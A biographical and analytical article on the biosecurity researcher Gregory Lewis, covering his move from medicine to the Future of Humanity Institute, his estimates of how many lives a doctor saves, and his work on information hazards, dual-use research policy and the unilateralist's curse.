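# Gregory Lewis: from medicine and public health to biosecurity research

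## Career from hospital medicine to biosecurity

Gregory Lewis is a British doctor who left hospital medicine for public health, then moved into research on biological catastrophes. By April 2020 he was acting head of the biosecurity group at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre at Oxford University. He also writes on forecasting, statistics and how far people should trust their own judgement. Most of this work grew out of effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to help others.

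Biosecurity is work to prevent, detect and limit harm from the misuse of biology, and in Lewis's field the word often also covers accidents and pandemics. Lewis studies a small, extreme part of it called global catastrophic biological risks (GCBRs), the risks of biological events so severe that they could permanently damage humanity's future or end it. An episode of the podcast of the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, *#74* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), recorded Lewis's view that no pandemic in history has been that severe, including the Black Death, the influenza of 1918 and COVID-19, which was then a few months old.

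### Medicine at Cambridge

At about fourteen, Lewis decided to become a doctor. He told Stafforini in *How can doctors do the most good?* that he was good at science and wanted to do good, and thought the same was true of doctors. The 2015 interview began as research for the philosopher William MacAskill's book *Doing Good Better*. Lewis almost chose philosophy instead, but thought he could do more good as a doctor, and he spent six years qualifying at Cambridge.

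Lewis kept up philosophy as a hobby, which led him to Peter Unger's *Living High and Letting Die* (1996). The book argues that people in rich countries ought to give a great deal to save lives elsewhere. Lewis was persuaded and, while still a student, committed to giving away 10% of his future earnings. Unger also briefly suggests that philosophers might leave academia for corporate law or other lucrative work in order to donate more, an idea that effective altruists now call earning to give. Lewis remembered reading those paragraphs and agreeing with them, but for some time he did not think they applied to his own choice of career, because he expected to do good by treating patients and regarded his donations as a bonus.

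Other doctors had already given him reasons to doubt the first half of that plan. One, who worked in paediatrics, told him that giving life-saving treatment never felt like saving lives, because if they hadn't been there, the hospital would have called the doctor down the hall, who would have done the same. Lewis was disappointed but not much troubled. He decided that his earlier zeal had been naive and that a modest contribution was still worth making.

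Contact with MacAskill and with Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, changed his mind a couple of years after he read Unger. The two had founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a share of their income to effective charities, and MacAskill had also co-founded 80,000 Hours. Lewis volunteered for both organisations at Cambridge. He began to ask how much good a doctor does compared with what the same person could do otherwise, and his estimate was far lower than he had hoped.

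He told a shorter version of the story on the podcast in 2020, naming Unger and MacAskill but not Ord. The earlier version is the better guide to the order of events because it is more detailed and he gave it closer to the time.

### From the wards to public health

Lewis nonetheless went on to practise as a junior doctor, a qualified doctor still training under the supervision of senior specialists. New medical graduates in Britain begin with two "foundation" years spread over several departments. Lewis did the first at Milton Keynes Hospital and the second at Oxford University Hospitals, according to The Org's staff profile *Gregory Lewis*, which gives no dates for either post. He told Lempel in April 2020 that he had last treated a patient five years before, so his clinical work ended around 2015.

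Lewis next worked as a public health registrar in the east of England. A registrar is a doctor training as a specialist, and training in public health covers work for whole populations, such as vaccination programmes, outbreak control, and advice to local government and the health service. Stafforini introduced him as a doctor in this training, and The Org lists his employer as Health Education East of England, which then ran medical training in the region. Lewis also took a master's degree in public health at Cambridge. Lempel introduced him on the podcast as a former clinical fellow in public health medicine, which may be another name for the same job.

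The date of this move is unclear. In the podcast Lewis dated his turn towards public health to "around 2012" and mentioned it together with his first interest in longtermism, the view that the effects of present actions on the far future matter a great deal morally. But if he was still seeing patients in 2015, he can hardly have left hospital medicine for good in 2012. He probably began to think along these lines around 2012 and changed jobs later.

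Lewis briefly explained his choice of public health to Lempel and colleagues. He had concluded that clinical work did less good than he had assumed, so he looked for something "related to, or instead of medicine" with a higher impact, and public health seemed promising. In his interview with Stafforini, he singled out jobs on the edge of medicine, such as chief medical officer or the researcher who makes the breakthrough for a malaria vaccine. He thought such careers might do more good than even a doctor's donations, though their value was hard to quantify and the chance of getting one was small. He did not say that this was why he became a registrar, but it is consistent with that choice, since public health is the usual training for doctors who go on to advise governments.

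When Lempel asked what had driven so large a change, Lewis said people often suggested to him that he had not enjoyed clinical practice and was eager for an excuse to leave. "I don't think that's true actually," he said, adding that he still missed the patients. He had felt a little like a hero on the wards, a feeling he thought most doctors grow out of but which he still had when he left. He would have liked to say that he had weighed the considerations and gone where they led, and he hoped this was mostly true. But he suspected that he also had less creditable motives, and said he did not know what they were.

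Lewis's account of his career change, given years later, may not be fully reliable, but earlier evidence supports it. While still working in a hospital, he told Stafforini that his career was "immensely personally fulfilling and interesting". By then he had also raised his donations from 10% to about half of his income, so he was already making a real financial sacrifice for the principles he later gave as his reason for leaving. However, he told Lempel that the decision had not felt hard, and that he was glad to be rid of the long hours, the stress and having few nights and weekends free. Relief at leaving these conditions may well have made the move easier, but dislike of the work itself seems a poor explanation for it.

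Lewis has since held other doctors to the standard he had applied to himself. In *All of Gregory_Lewis's Comments + Replies*, he responded to an update from High Impact Medicine, a group that brings effective altruism to medical professionals. He objected that the group seemed to start from its members' existing careers and then look for the best way to reconcile them with effective altruism. He argued that someone with a passion for HIV or education would be told to compare that cause soberly with the alternatives, and he saw no reason to treat a commitment to medicine differently. Not everyone in the discussion accepted this demanding standard.

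### The Future of Humanity Institute

Lewis's last career move, from public health to biosecurity, grew out of his interest in the long-term future. People worried about that future were then mostly discussing other dangers, such as artificial intelligence. Lewis wondered whether some biological threats might be as serious, and his training made this a natural question for him to pursue.

The Org lists Lewis as a research fellow at the Center for Health Security, a centre at Johns Hopkins University in the United States that studies epidemics and biological threats. It also lists him as a fellow of the Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity Initiative (ELBI), which the same centre runs for people early in their careers. Neither entry is dated, and both may refer to the same fellowship.

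The same listing dates his arrival at FHI to October 2017, which agrees with his remark to Lempel that he had moved there "a couple of years ago". The philosopher Nick Bostrom had founded the institute in 2005 to study large questions about humanity's prospects, especially the risks of extinction or permanent collapse. Lewis soon began writing on the subject for a wider public. In *Horsepox synthesis*, an essay for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Lewis (2018) asked whether one group of scientists had gone ahead with work that should have been left alone.

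By April 2020 he was acting head of the institute's biosecurity research group, and he told Lempel and colleagues that the role combined several jobs. One was strategy, which meant working out where the greatest risks lie and which measures would reduce them most. For this he borrowed concepts from other fields, including the offence-defence balance, which his colleagues Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe had studied. The concept concerns whether the structure of a conflict favours the attacker or the defender, and how that changes as both sides put in more resources. Lewis wanted to know whether advances in biotechnology would tilt that balance, and what could give defenders a lasting advantage. He was also looking at the policy side of genetic engineering attribution, which means inferring from an engineered genetic sequence who probably made it. He advised people considering entering the field,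 and had just written a long introduction to it for 80,000 Hours. He thought he was probably spreading himself too thin. He also said that in a strange sense he hoped his work would not prove very important, because that would mean the danger was not real.

Lewis briefly reconsidered clinical work during the pandemic. The General Medical Council, which licenses British doctors, had re-registered people who had left practice in recent years, including Lewis, so he could in theory return to a ward. He was undecided. Clinical skills fade quickly, and he had looked up research suggesting that they take considerable effort to recover after two years away. He expected to be "a reasonably bad frontline doctor at least at first", and thought he might be more useful working on policy.

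Lewis was also a doctoral student throughout this time, and he told Lempel that the doctorate was his main occupation. He was working in mathematical biology, trying to work out in fairly abstract terms when an immune system is evolutionarily beneficial, and he hoped the answer would also help with his work on catastrophic risk. He belonged to the Oxford biologist Mike Bonsall's Mathematical Ecology Research Group, in a project on existential risk, biosecurity and biotechnology. In *Gregory Lewis*, his undated profile on the biology department's website, he described his research as still "in the larval stage".

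It is unclear whether he finished the doctorate. The Org lists an Oxford doctorate in mathematical biology among his qualifications, but the same entry calls him a doctoral scholar at FHI, and staff profiles often list degrees still under way. A thesis deposited with the university would confirm that he finished. Without one, it is safest to say only that he was working towards the doctorate in April 2020.

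FHI closed in April 2024.

### Open Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving

Much of the money for work on catastrophic biological risks comes from a single American foundation, long known as Open Philanthropy. It was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, according to *Holden Karnofsky*, a wiki page about one of its former chief executives. The foundation entered the field in 2015, five years before COVID-19. It said it did so partly because it saw little philanthropic support for such work and thought private donors could play a different role from governments. It has made more than 140 grants totaling over $260 million, according to Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness*. Grant recipients work on affordable respiratory protection for essential workers, detecting pathogens through broad genetic sequencing, ultraviolet light that disinfects shared rooms, and rules for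 research that could be used for harm as well as good.

The head of this programme, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, came from FHI, where he spent five years, first as a programme manager and later as director of research. According to Open Philanthropy's *Andrew Snyder-Beattie*, he developed programmes across the institute, including those on biosecurity. Before FHI, he was a researcher at a personalised medicine start-up. He has an Oxford doctorate in zoology, went through the same Johns Hopkins fellowship as Lewis, and was one of Lewis's co-authors on a paper about dangerous biological information. At the foundation, he was first programme director and is now managing director for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness. In that post he directs more than $200 million in grants and leads internal research, according to Coefficient Giving's *Andrew Snyder-Beattie*.

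Lewis's own connection with the foundation is much harder to establish. He is not among the eleven people Coefficient Giving lists on its biosecurity team, who range from the managing director to the operations lead. On the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, he describes his output as "mostly bio, occasionally forecasting/epistemics, sometimes stats/medicine, too often invective", and names no employer. The eight posts he published there between July 2020 and December 2023 are about uncertainty, probability and forecasting. He has also pursued this interest as a "superforecaster" for Good Judgment, a company that sells predictions by people with unusually accurate records. All of this would be consistent with a spell at Open Philanthropy after FHI, but none of it shows when he joined, what title he held or what he worked on.

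His most recent documented position, in August 2026, was as a contractor with Forethought, a research organisation that supported him while he wrote an essay on measuring artificial intelligence. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argued that existing tests can usually rank AI systems but cannot show how much better one is than another, because a step on the scale may represent different amounts of ability at different points. He drew largely on psychologists' long experience with exams and IQ tests. The contract does not rule out other work, including at Coefficient Giving, but his absence from its team list suggests that he is no longer on its biosecurity staff, if he ever was.

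## How many lives a doctor saves

Lewis's doubts about hospital medicine rested on a calculation he has redone several times since 2012. The latest version is a three-part series from 2023, which begins with 80,000 Hours' *How many lives does a doctor save? (Part 1)*. Lewis works out how much good the average British doctor does, then how much one more doctor would add, and then what else the same person could do. His answer falls from about 70 lives in a career to one or two.

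Lewis measures the good a doctor does in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) averted. One DALY is a year of healthy life lost to early death or illness. Each condition has a weight between 0 (full health) and 1 (no better than death). Moderate dementia has a weight of 0.377, so sparing someone about three years of it counts as much as giving them one extra year of healthy life. Lewis treats 30 averted DALYs as one life saved.

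The weights are open to dispute. People who have a condition usually rate it as less severe than the general public does, and strict use of DALYs can give disabled patients lower priority for treatment. Lewis accepts these problems but thinks the measure is good enough for a rough estimate.

### The average doctor

Life expectancy in Britain has doubled since the 1800s, from about 40 to about 80, mostly because of better food, sanitation, safer work and greater wealth. Medicine accounts for only a small part of the increase. Deaths from tuberculosis, for example, had fallen by about 80% before doctors had an effective drug for it.

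To estimate medicine's share, Lewis used the work of John Bunker, Howard Frazier and Frederick Mosteller. They listed the most important treatments, took the benefit of each from clinical trials, and multiplied it by how often doctors use the treatment. They credited medicine with about 5 of the 30 years by which life expectancy had risen in their population, and with relieving another 5 years of poor health. Lewis weighted the years of poor health at 0.25, so relieving them counts as averting 1.25 DALYs. Adding the 5 years of life gives 6.25 DALYs per person, or 6,250 per 1,000 people. Britain has about 3 doctors per 1,000 people, so each averts about 2,100 DALYs, equivalent to saving about 70 lives.

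The weight of 0.25 is a guess. Lewis considers anything from 0.1 to 0.5 defensible, and the result varies only between about 1,800 and 2,500 DALYs across that range. The trial data are a bigger worry, because treatments usually work less well in ordinary practice than in trials.

The division also contains an error. The 6.25 DALYs build up over a lifetime of about 80 years, but a medical career lasts about 40, so 1,000 people need two successive sets of three doctors. Dividing by six gives about 1,000 DALYs, or 35 lives, per doctor. The next step uses yearly rates, which avoids the problem.

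### One more doctor

Someone deciding whether to become a doctor needs to know their marginal impact, which is the difference that one more doctor makes. When Lewis left clinical practice, his colleagues took over his most important work and dropped their own least important tasks, so the health service lost only those tasks.

In 80,000 Hours' *How many lives does a doctor save? (Part 2)*, he estimated this loss by plotting each country's yearly DALYs against its number of doctors. Ill health falls steeply up to about 50 doctors per 100,000 people and then levels off. Lewis fitted this curve, where D is the number of doctors per 100,000:

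DALYs per 100,000 people = 500,000 / (8.96 + D) + 25,060

His footnote gives the first number as 50,000. This must be a misprint, because with 50,000 the curve gives about 25,222 DALYs at Britain's 300 doctors, and one more doctor would avert only half a DALY. With 500,000, the curve gives his published figures of 26,678 DALYs at 300 doctors and 26,673 at 301. One more doctor averts about 5 DALYs a year, or 200 DALYs over 40 years, which is about 7 lives.

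This calculation treats doctors as the only reason some countries are healthier than others. Rich countries can afford more doctors, but they also have cleaner water, better schools and better food, and the calculation counts the health benefits of all these as effects of doctors. Statisticians call this confounding. In his master's dissertation, Lewis tried to remove it with a regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. He included wealth, education, sanitation and inequality alongside the number of doctors.

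Countries with more doctors still had less ill health, but the effect fell by half, to about 2.5 DALYs a year for each doctor. It was not statistically significant, so the data could not rule out an effect of zero. At face value, it amounts to 100 DALYs over a career, or about 3 lives.

Lewis then reduced his estimate twice more, using his own judgement. Countries with more doctors also tend to have more nurses, laboratory staff and other health workers. Lewis doubted that doctors deserve more credit than all these others combined, so he divided the estimate by at least two.

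Lewis made the second cut for replaceability, the extent to which someone else would have done the same work. Medical schools have a more or less fixed number of places, so if one applicant doesn't apply, another gets in. An extra applicant lets the schools be slightly choosier, but that does much less good than an extra doctor, so Lewis halved the figure again. Halving it exactly twice would leave 25 DALYs, a little under one life. He settled on about one DALY for each year of work, or "one or two" lives in a career.

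### How the answer fell

Lewis's first version, *How many lives does a doctor save?* (2012), gave much higher estimates, in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which measure healthy years gained. It credited the average doctor with about 2,600 QALYs, or 90 lives. To estimate the effect of one additional doctor, Lewis averaged the results of three methods. A curve of life expectancy against doctors gave 950 QALYs, a regression on data from wealthier countries gave 670, and a curve based on disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), which measure healthy years lost, gave 645. The average was about 760 QALYs, or 25 lives. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, then reduced this to 600 QALYs, or 20 lives, to account for replaceability.

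By the 2015 interview with Stafforini, Lewis had run a regression on worldwide data and lowered his estimate to about 200 DALYs, or 6 lives. In *Saving the World, and Healing the Sick*, an essay he wrote after about 18 months as a doctor, he estimated about 150 QALYs. An earlier career guide from 80,000 Hours used 140 healthy years, or 5 lives.

| Version | Average doctor | One more doctor | After controlling for wealth and other factors | After further corrections |
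|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 series | 2,600 QALYs (90 lives) | 760 QALYs (25 lives) | 670 QALYs, averaged into the 760 | 600 QALYs (20 lives) |
| 2015 interview | 2,250 healthy years (80 lives) | 400–800 healthy years (20–30 lives) | 200 DALYs (6 lives) | At least halved |
| 2023 series | 2,100 DALYs (70 lives) | 200 DALYs (7 lives) | 100 DALYs (3 lives) | About 40 DALYs (1–2 lives) |

The figure of 200 DALYs appears in both 2015 and 2023, but only the 2015 figure allowed for confounding. Most of the fall between the 2012 and 2023 series comes from the simple curve based on DALYs, which gave 645 DALYs per career in 2012 and 200 in 2023. Lewis did not explain that drop. Controlling for wealth and other factors then reduced the 2023 figure from 200 to 100. The 2012 regression had made much less difference, perhaps because it covered only wealthier countries and included fewer factors.

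### How far to trust it

The regression has only about 200 data points, one for each country, and its factors are correlated. Rich countries tend to have more doctors, more schooling and better sanitation, so it is hard to tell which of these improves health. If Lewis adds too many factors, the model starts fitting noise, but if he leaves out an important one, he may attribute its effect to doctors.

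Lewis expects better analysis to lower the figure further. That is likely but not certain, because some errors could make the current figure too low. For instance, older and sicker populations may have more doctors, which would hide some of the good those doctors do.

The choice of curve affects the estimate more than Lewis allows. He argues that any reasonable curve will be very flat at Britain's number of doctors, but the estimate depends on how flat, and a curve that falls by 2 DALYs per doctor looks much the same on a graph as one that falls by 10. The size of the step has less effect. Averaging the gain over an increase from 300 doctors to 400 gives about 4 DALYs per doctor instead of 5.

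A rough check from the 2012 series supports the lower figures. The National Health Service would pay about £25,000 for a treatment that adds one QALY. If it gets equal value from spending on staff, a doctor on the average salary of about £70,000 should add nearly 3 QALYs a year, or 120 in a career. Lewis set this method aside because he doubted that assumption, but the result is close to his 2023 estimate of 100 DALYs. A few lives per career therefore seems a reasonable estimate for a typical British doctor, though the evidence is too weak to choose between three lives and one.

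One reader of the 2015 essay, who saw about 50 patients a day, objected that Lewis had overlooked the effect of advice, such as persuading someone to stop smoking. But comparisons between countries include the effect of anything doctors do that improves health, including advice. DALYs leave out other kinds of good. Lewis wrote that he was proudest of helping a lonely man with dementia speak to his wife on the telephone. He admitted that such an act counts for very little in QALYs, but added that they also don't capture the tragedy of each child's death from malaria.

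### The doctor who is better than average

Patients gain when a good doctor takes a place that would have gone to a worse one. Todd had allowed for this in 2012. He estimated that each additional person willing to be a doctor adds about 0.6 of a doctor to the workforce and displaces 0.4 of one. If the displaced doctors come from the worst tenth, the improvement in quality is worth another 0.2. That makes 0.8 in all, which is how he got from 760 QALYs to 600. For someone in the best tenth, he put the total at 1.6.

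In 80,000 Hours' *How many lives does a doctor save? (Part 3)*, Lewis answered the objection by imagining a heart surgeon ten times better than average, with 2% of patients dying instead of 20%. He argued that even this surgeon would save only 18 more patients in every hundred than an average one.

The example does not help his case much. A surgeon who did ten such operations a year in place of an average colleague would save nearly two extra patients a year. Even if each gained only ten healthy years, the surgeon would avert 18 DALYs a year, compared with the one that Lewis credits to a typical doctor.

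His other replies are stronger. Doctors treat one patient at a time, so nobody can see ten times as many as a colleague. Good medicine mostly means following the usual protocol, which leaves little room for brilliance. Applicants can hardly know in advance that they will be exceptional. These are good reasons not to plan a career around being that surgeon, but someone who did turn out to be exceptional could do far more good than the estimate implies.

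### Donations and earning to give

In his first year as a doctor, from August 2013 to July 2014, Lewis earned £33,214 and gave away £10,836, according to *Saving the World, and Healing the Sick*. About half of the donations went to highly effective global health charities and half to research into how to do the most good.

In the 2023 series he rounded the total to £10,000 and counted only the £5,000 for global health, then worth about $8,000. He used the charity evaluator GiveWell's figure of about $5,000 to save a life, and so estimated that this money saved about 1.6 lives. His clinical work that year averted perhaps 2.5 DALYs, or 0.1 lives, and he thought that estimate was generous. In his first 18 months he could think of one patient whose life he might have saved, a 92-year-old woman, and he shared the credit with the nurses and everyone else who treated her.

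Estimates of what donations achieve have also fallen. In 2012 Lewis assumed that a leading malaria charity could add a QALY for $25, but the newer estimate of $5,000 per life saved works out at about $167 per DALY. He calculated in 2012 that donating 10% of an average doctor's salary would do about 30 times as much good as the doctor's own work. At the newer price, the same donations would save about 96 lives, still roughly 30 times the 3 lives that his regression suggests a doctor saves.

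A doctor can save more lives by moving to a poorer country. Burundi has about 10 doctors per 100,000 people, and 80,000 Hours estimates that one more would avert 141 DALYs a year, compared with 2.5 in Britain. Over 40 years, that is nearly 190 lives. Matching this would take about $940,000 in donations, compared with $17,000 for a British career. Lewis pointed out that a well-paid doctor could donate that much, since it comes to roughly $25,000 a year and the average American doctor earns about $200,000.

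The Burundian figure is much less certain than the British one. Without the regression's controls, Lewis's simple curve would give more than 1,300 DALYs a year. He also suspected that very poor countries may need sanitation, nutrition and community health workers more than they need highly trained doctors.

This comparison made Lewis a public example of earning to give, an idea he had come across years before in Unger's book. MacAskill told his story in *Doing Good Better* (2015). *Stop the Robot Apocalypse*, the philosopher Amia Srinivasan's review of the book, reported an illustration in which a doctor in a poor country saves 300 lives over a career, while a financier who gives $50,000 a year to a malaria charity saves about 580. TIME's *How to Do Well When You Do Good* described Lewis's own choice as saving four lives a year in a poor country or dozens a year through donations.

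Srinivasan objected that the less certain the figures are, the less such a calculation adds to common sense. That is a fair criticism of precise totals like these, but it applies less to Lewis's comparison of practising medicine in Britain with donating, which would hold even if either figure were several times too high or too low.

TIME reported that Lewis "chose to earn in order to give". He had planned to do this by choosing a lucrative specialty, but his career turned out differently. He told Stafforini that consultants' average earnings varied about threefold between specialties, depending mostly on how much private work they could do. In *Log-normal lamentations*, in May 2015, he still described earning to give as his path, so far as he had one. He had given about £15,000 by then, while several people he knew in finance had each given around ten times as much. He did not think this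 made his own gifts less valuable, since a child treated with his money benefits just as much whatever others give.

But it did weaken the case for staying in medicine. If most of the good a doctor does comes from donating money, a better-paid job would let them do more. Some other kind of direct work might also do more good than either treating patients or donating.

Lewis's main example was medical research, because one discovery can improve the work of every doctor. Before vaccination, polio paralysed hundreds of thousands of people a year, so bringing the vaccine forward by a single week would have spared thousands. The same reasoning led him to consider work outside medicine, and eventually to biological risk. But this work lacked the kind of evidence that had made his original comparison persuasive. Nobody could estimate the value of a research career in the way that GiveWell could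 roughly estimate the cost of saving a life through donations.

### The estimate in 2026

80,000 Hours still uses the estimate. On the podcast EconTalk (2026), Todd said that a doctor in Britain saves about one life for every ten years of work, though the figure could be several times higher or lower. At that rate, a doctor saves about four lives in a career. In 80,000 Hours' *Can one person make a difference?*, a doctor in rural India or Nigeria has 2 to 10 times the impact of one in a rich country and saves 6 to 30 lives, which implies that the doctor in a rich country saves about three.

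Both figures are close to Lewis's regression result and above his final estimate of one or two lives. Three or four is the better number to quote because it is based on at least some data, while he made the last two halvings on judgement alone.

The podcast's host, Russ Roberts, did not dispute the arithmetic, but replied that a doctor who takes a place someone else would have filled can still try to be kinder and more effective than that person. Todd agreed that kindness in daily life matters, but said people should also think about the largest problems facing civilisation.

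## Dangerous biological information and deference to others

Laboratories can lock up a dangerous microbe, but nobody can take back published knowledge of how to make or alter one. Nick Bostrom, FHI's founder, called this kind of danger an information hazard, meaning the risk that spreading true information may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2018) argued that biology's existing safeguards were poorly suited to such hazards. Lewis wrote the paper with Piers Millett, Anders Sandberg, Andrew Snyder-Beattie (who later moved to Open Philanthropy) and Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins.

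### Openness and secrecy

Lewis and colleagues thought that people often oversimplify decisions about hazardous research by treating them as a search for the right balance between openness, which speeds up science, and secrecy, which protects the public.

Much biological information is dual use, meaning it can be used for good or harm. Research on a pathogen that might cause a pandemic helps health agencies prepare, but it might also help someone start one. An alarming result can do good if it prompts people to build defences. Lists of dangerous experiments miss part of the problem. American policy at the time, for example, covered seven kinds of experiment on certain listed organisms, and it was easy to imagine hazardous work outside it.

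The hazard also depends on who might use the information. Even with perfect instructions, only something like a state can build a nuclear weapon, while one person can exploit a flaw in a bank's software. Publishing an easily discovered fact does little harm if the likely attackers are few and highly skilled, because they probably know it already, and defenders benefit. If they are numerous and unskilled, it may get some of them past an obstacle they could not have overcome alone.

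Both publishing and withholding dangerous information can backfire. American worry about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start a biological programme. Secrecy can slow the response to an emergency and lead well-meaning scientists to stumble into a danger that others already knew about. Trying to suppress a result late is often the worst option, because people learn from a public row over publication that the result is worth reading.

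### Three disputes over publication

In 2001, Australian researchers looking for a way to control mice published work on mousepox, a relative of smallpox. The work raised fears that someone could make a vaccine-resistant form of smallpox. Some critics said the team should not have published it. Another group at the same institution said the result was predictable, so the team should not have done the experiment. The Australian government thought publishing was safer, because otherwise another laboratory might unknowingly make the same mistake. Some experts even thought the paper had helped by prompting work on smallpox drugs.

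The second dispute began in 2011, when two teams studied whether H5N1 bird flu could become contagious between mammals. This was gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties. An American advisory board recommended against publishing the two papers. A moratorium on such research followed, along with meetings between governments and, eventually, new checks on projects before funding. Opponents thought the scientists were creating a danger instead of studying one. Supporters said the results would help health agencies recognise dangerous strains in nature. They had reason to worry about H5N1, which had killed 454 of the 860 people with confirmed infections. This fatality rate is 53%, not the 58% given in the paper, compared with 2.5% for the influenza of 1918.

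In both disputes the argument over publication came after the scientists already had their results, when every option had serious drawbacks.

The third case, botulinum toxin H, is the best evidence against secrecy. In 2013 scientists reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise. They asked to publish without its genetic sequence, and the journal agreed because there was no treatment. But withholding the sequence also limited the number of laboratories that could develop a treatment or check the claim. When other laboratories obtained the bacteria, they found that the toxin was less novel than reported and that an existing antitoxin worked. The danger was much smaller than the scientists had thought, and secrecy had helped to hide their mistake.

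The same problem affects biosecurity more widely. If researchers say that something is dangerous but withhold the details, outsiders cannot check whether they are right. Lewis and colleagues conceded that too much caution can get in the way of assessing a risk, and that people might need to disclose hazards widely to manage them. They also said that censorship might merely drive worrying research underground.

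Their own evidence has a related weakness. All three cases became public, and a hazard successfully kept secret could not appear in such a list. The cases can show how secrecy fails, but they cannot be used to estimate how often it works.

### What the paper recommends

The first recommendation is to anticipate hazards before the work starts. Lewis and colleagues did not think anyone could draw a clear line around risky biology, so they offered rules of thumb. Information is more hazardous if it adds a lot to what is already widely available, especially if it supplies the hardest missing piece. It can also become more hazardous over time as technology gets cheaper. Uncertainty is usually a reason for caution, because underestimating a serious hazard is worse than overestimating it.

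They then recommend starting from the worst plausible outcome and comparing how much the information would help good and bad actors. The worst plausible outcome for botulinum toxin H was a new weapon of terror, not a global catastrophe, and the benefits of quicker checking probably favoured at least limited disclosure. The mousepox work could plausibly have led to an epidemic that threatened civilisation, so the case for publishing it had to be much stronger.

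Finally, scientists should disclose hazardous information in the way that most disadvantages bad actors. Options between full publication and silence include checking who gets access to the details, or publishing a result without drawing attention to its possible misuse. H5N1 is still a hard case, because publishing may help someone who wants to cause a pandemic, while withholding may leave health agencies less able to spot a natural one. The paper offers few other intermediate methods and says that finding more should be a priority.

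Anticipating hazards is the most useful of the three recommendations, because it applies while stopping is still easy. But it is hard to do, since scientists run experiments partly because they cannot predict the results.

### American policy in 2026

American rules now require some of this foresight. In July 2026 the White House approved the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, which replaced earlier policies on dual-use research. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". This means work that could seriously harm society and that aims at, or has a substantial risk of, any of seven outcomes, such as making a biological agent more transmissible or recreating an extinct one.

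Before applying for federal money, the lead scientist must decide whether the project meets this definition and confirm the decision in writing. If it might, the scientist and a committee at the institution must weigh the risks and benefits before submitting the proposal. If an agency is considering funding the project, the scientist and committee must write a fuller assessment and a plan for keeping the work within the rules, which an independent body reviews. That body may also audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project raises no concern. A scientist or institution that breaks the rules can lose federal funding for the life sciences for up to five years.

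The policy matches the first recommendation fairly well. It requires scientists to consider "informational" risks as well as biological and physical ones, and counts an information hazard as a possible harm to society. It also covers all biological agents, not just those on a list. But it bans purely computational research only where foreign institutions or people of concern are involved, even though computational research can produce hazardous information. It also leaves publication decisions mostly to journals, which it only encourages to consider extra review.

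Some of the system's deadlines fall in January 2027. The independent body was due by 18 October and guidance from the funding agencies by 17 November, although another passage gives the agencies until 16 January 2027. Institutions also have until 16 January to set up their committees. In July the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, said in its *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that projects it had already flagged would stay paused until it set its own requirements.

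Gronvall, Lewis's co-author, is among the policy's sharpest critics. She said it was meant to discourage all research on infectious disease, the Chinese news site Huxiu reported in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). About half of the 40 projects paused since 2025 concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter rules, thought the policy could turn out either too lax or too strict. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, the government's summary, says the policy is not intended to impede basic or applied research or its publication.

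Gronvall's criticism is consistent with the 2018 paper. She and her co-authors wanted scientists to think about hazards early but also to weigh each case. A ban with vague boundaries may lead institutions to avoid useful work as well.

### Horsepox and the unilateralist's curse

A rule about American funding has little effect on scientists in other countries. In February 2018, Lewis wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* about a team in Canada that had recreated horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox. *Private-Sector Research Could Pose a Pandemic Risk* (Epstein, 2023) describes the team as academics with pharmaceutical funding who wanted to develop a vaccine. Horsepox does not cause disease in people, but critics feared that the work would make it easier to recreate smallpox.

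The virologist David Evans first discussed the experiment at a World Health Organization meeting in November 2016. Two leading journals rejected the paper before PLOS One published it in January 2018, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018).

Lewis asked whether this was a case of the unilateralist's curse, which arises when many well-meaning actors can each take a step alone. Even if nearly all of them correctly judge that they should not, the one who most overrates the step can still take it.

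Suppose that ten laboratories each discover something that nobody should publish, and that each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding to publish it. The chance that a given laboratory holds back is 0.9, so the chance that all ten do is 0.9^10, or about 35%. The chance that at least one publishes is therefore:

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

Lewis's article imagined one scientist in a hundred going ahead. If a hundred scientists each had an independent 1% chance of making this mistake, the chance that at least one did so would be about 63%. With twenty laboratories that each had a 10% chance, it would be about 88%.

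The result depends on who gets to decide. If the ten laboratories voted and published only if at least six were in favour, the chance of a mistake would fall to about one in 7,000. It also depends on whether the laboratories judge independently. If all ten relied on the same argument, a flaw in it would mislead them all, and the chance of a mistake would stay at 10% however they decided.

Journals can create the same problem, because an author needs only one of them to accept a paper. The horsepox paper fits this pattern, since two journals rejected it before another accepted it. But journals reject papers for many reasons, and these rejections may have had nothing to do with security.

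The curse applies to the horsepox paper only if publishing it was a mistake, and the arithmetic does not show that it was. If publication does more good than harm, it helps to have many people who can each go ahead. Lewis used his title to ask whether the curse applied. Later that year, he and his co-authors cited horsepox as perhaps the latest sign that existing arrangements sometimes fail.

The 2026 American policy would probably not have prevented the experiment. It covers the recreation of extinct agents, but it bans only federal funding, and industry paid for this experiment. If the Canadian institution had also received American federal funds for the life sciences, the policy would have required it to report such work but would not have forbidden it.

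### Epistemic modesty

Lewis had already written about the more general question of how far people should trust their own judgement when others disagree. In his 2017 essay *In defence of epistemic modesty*, he argued that people should almost always base their beliefs on the balance of opinion among their peers and those better placed to judge. They should give their own view no more weight than any other peer's. The essay is mainly about what to believe, not when to act, and does not mention the unilateralist's curse.

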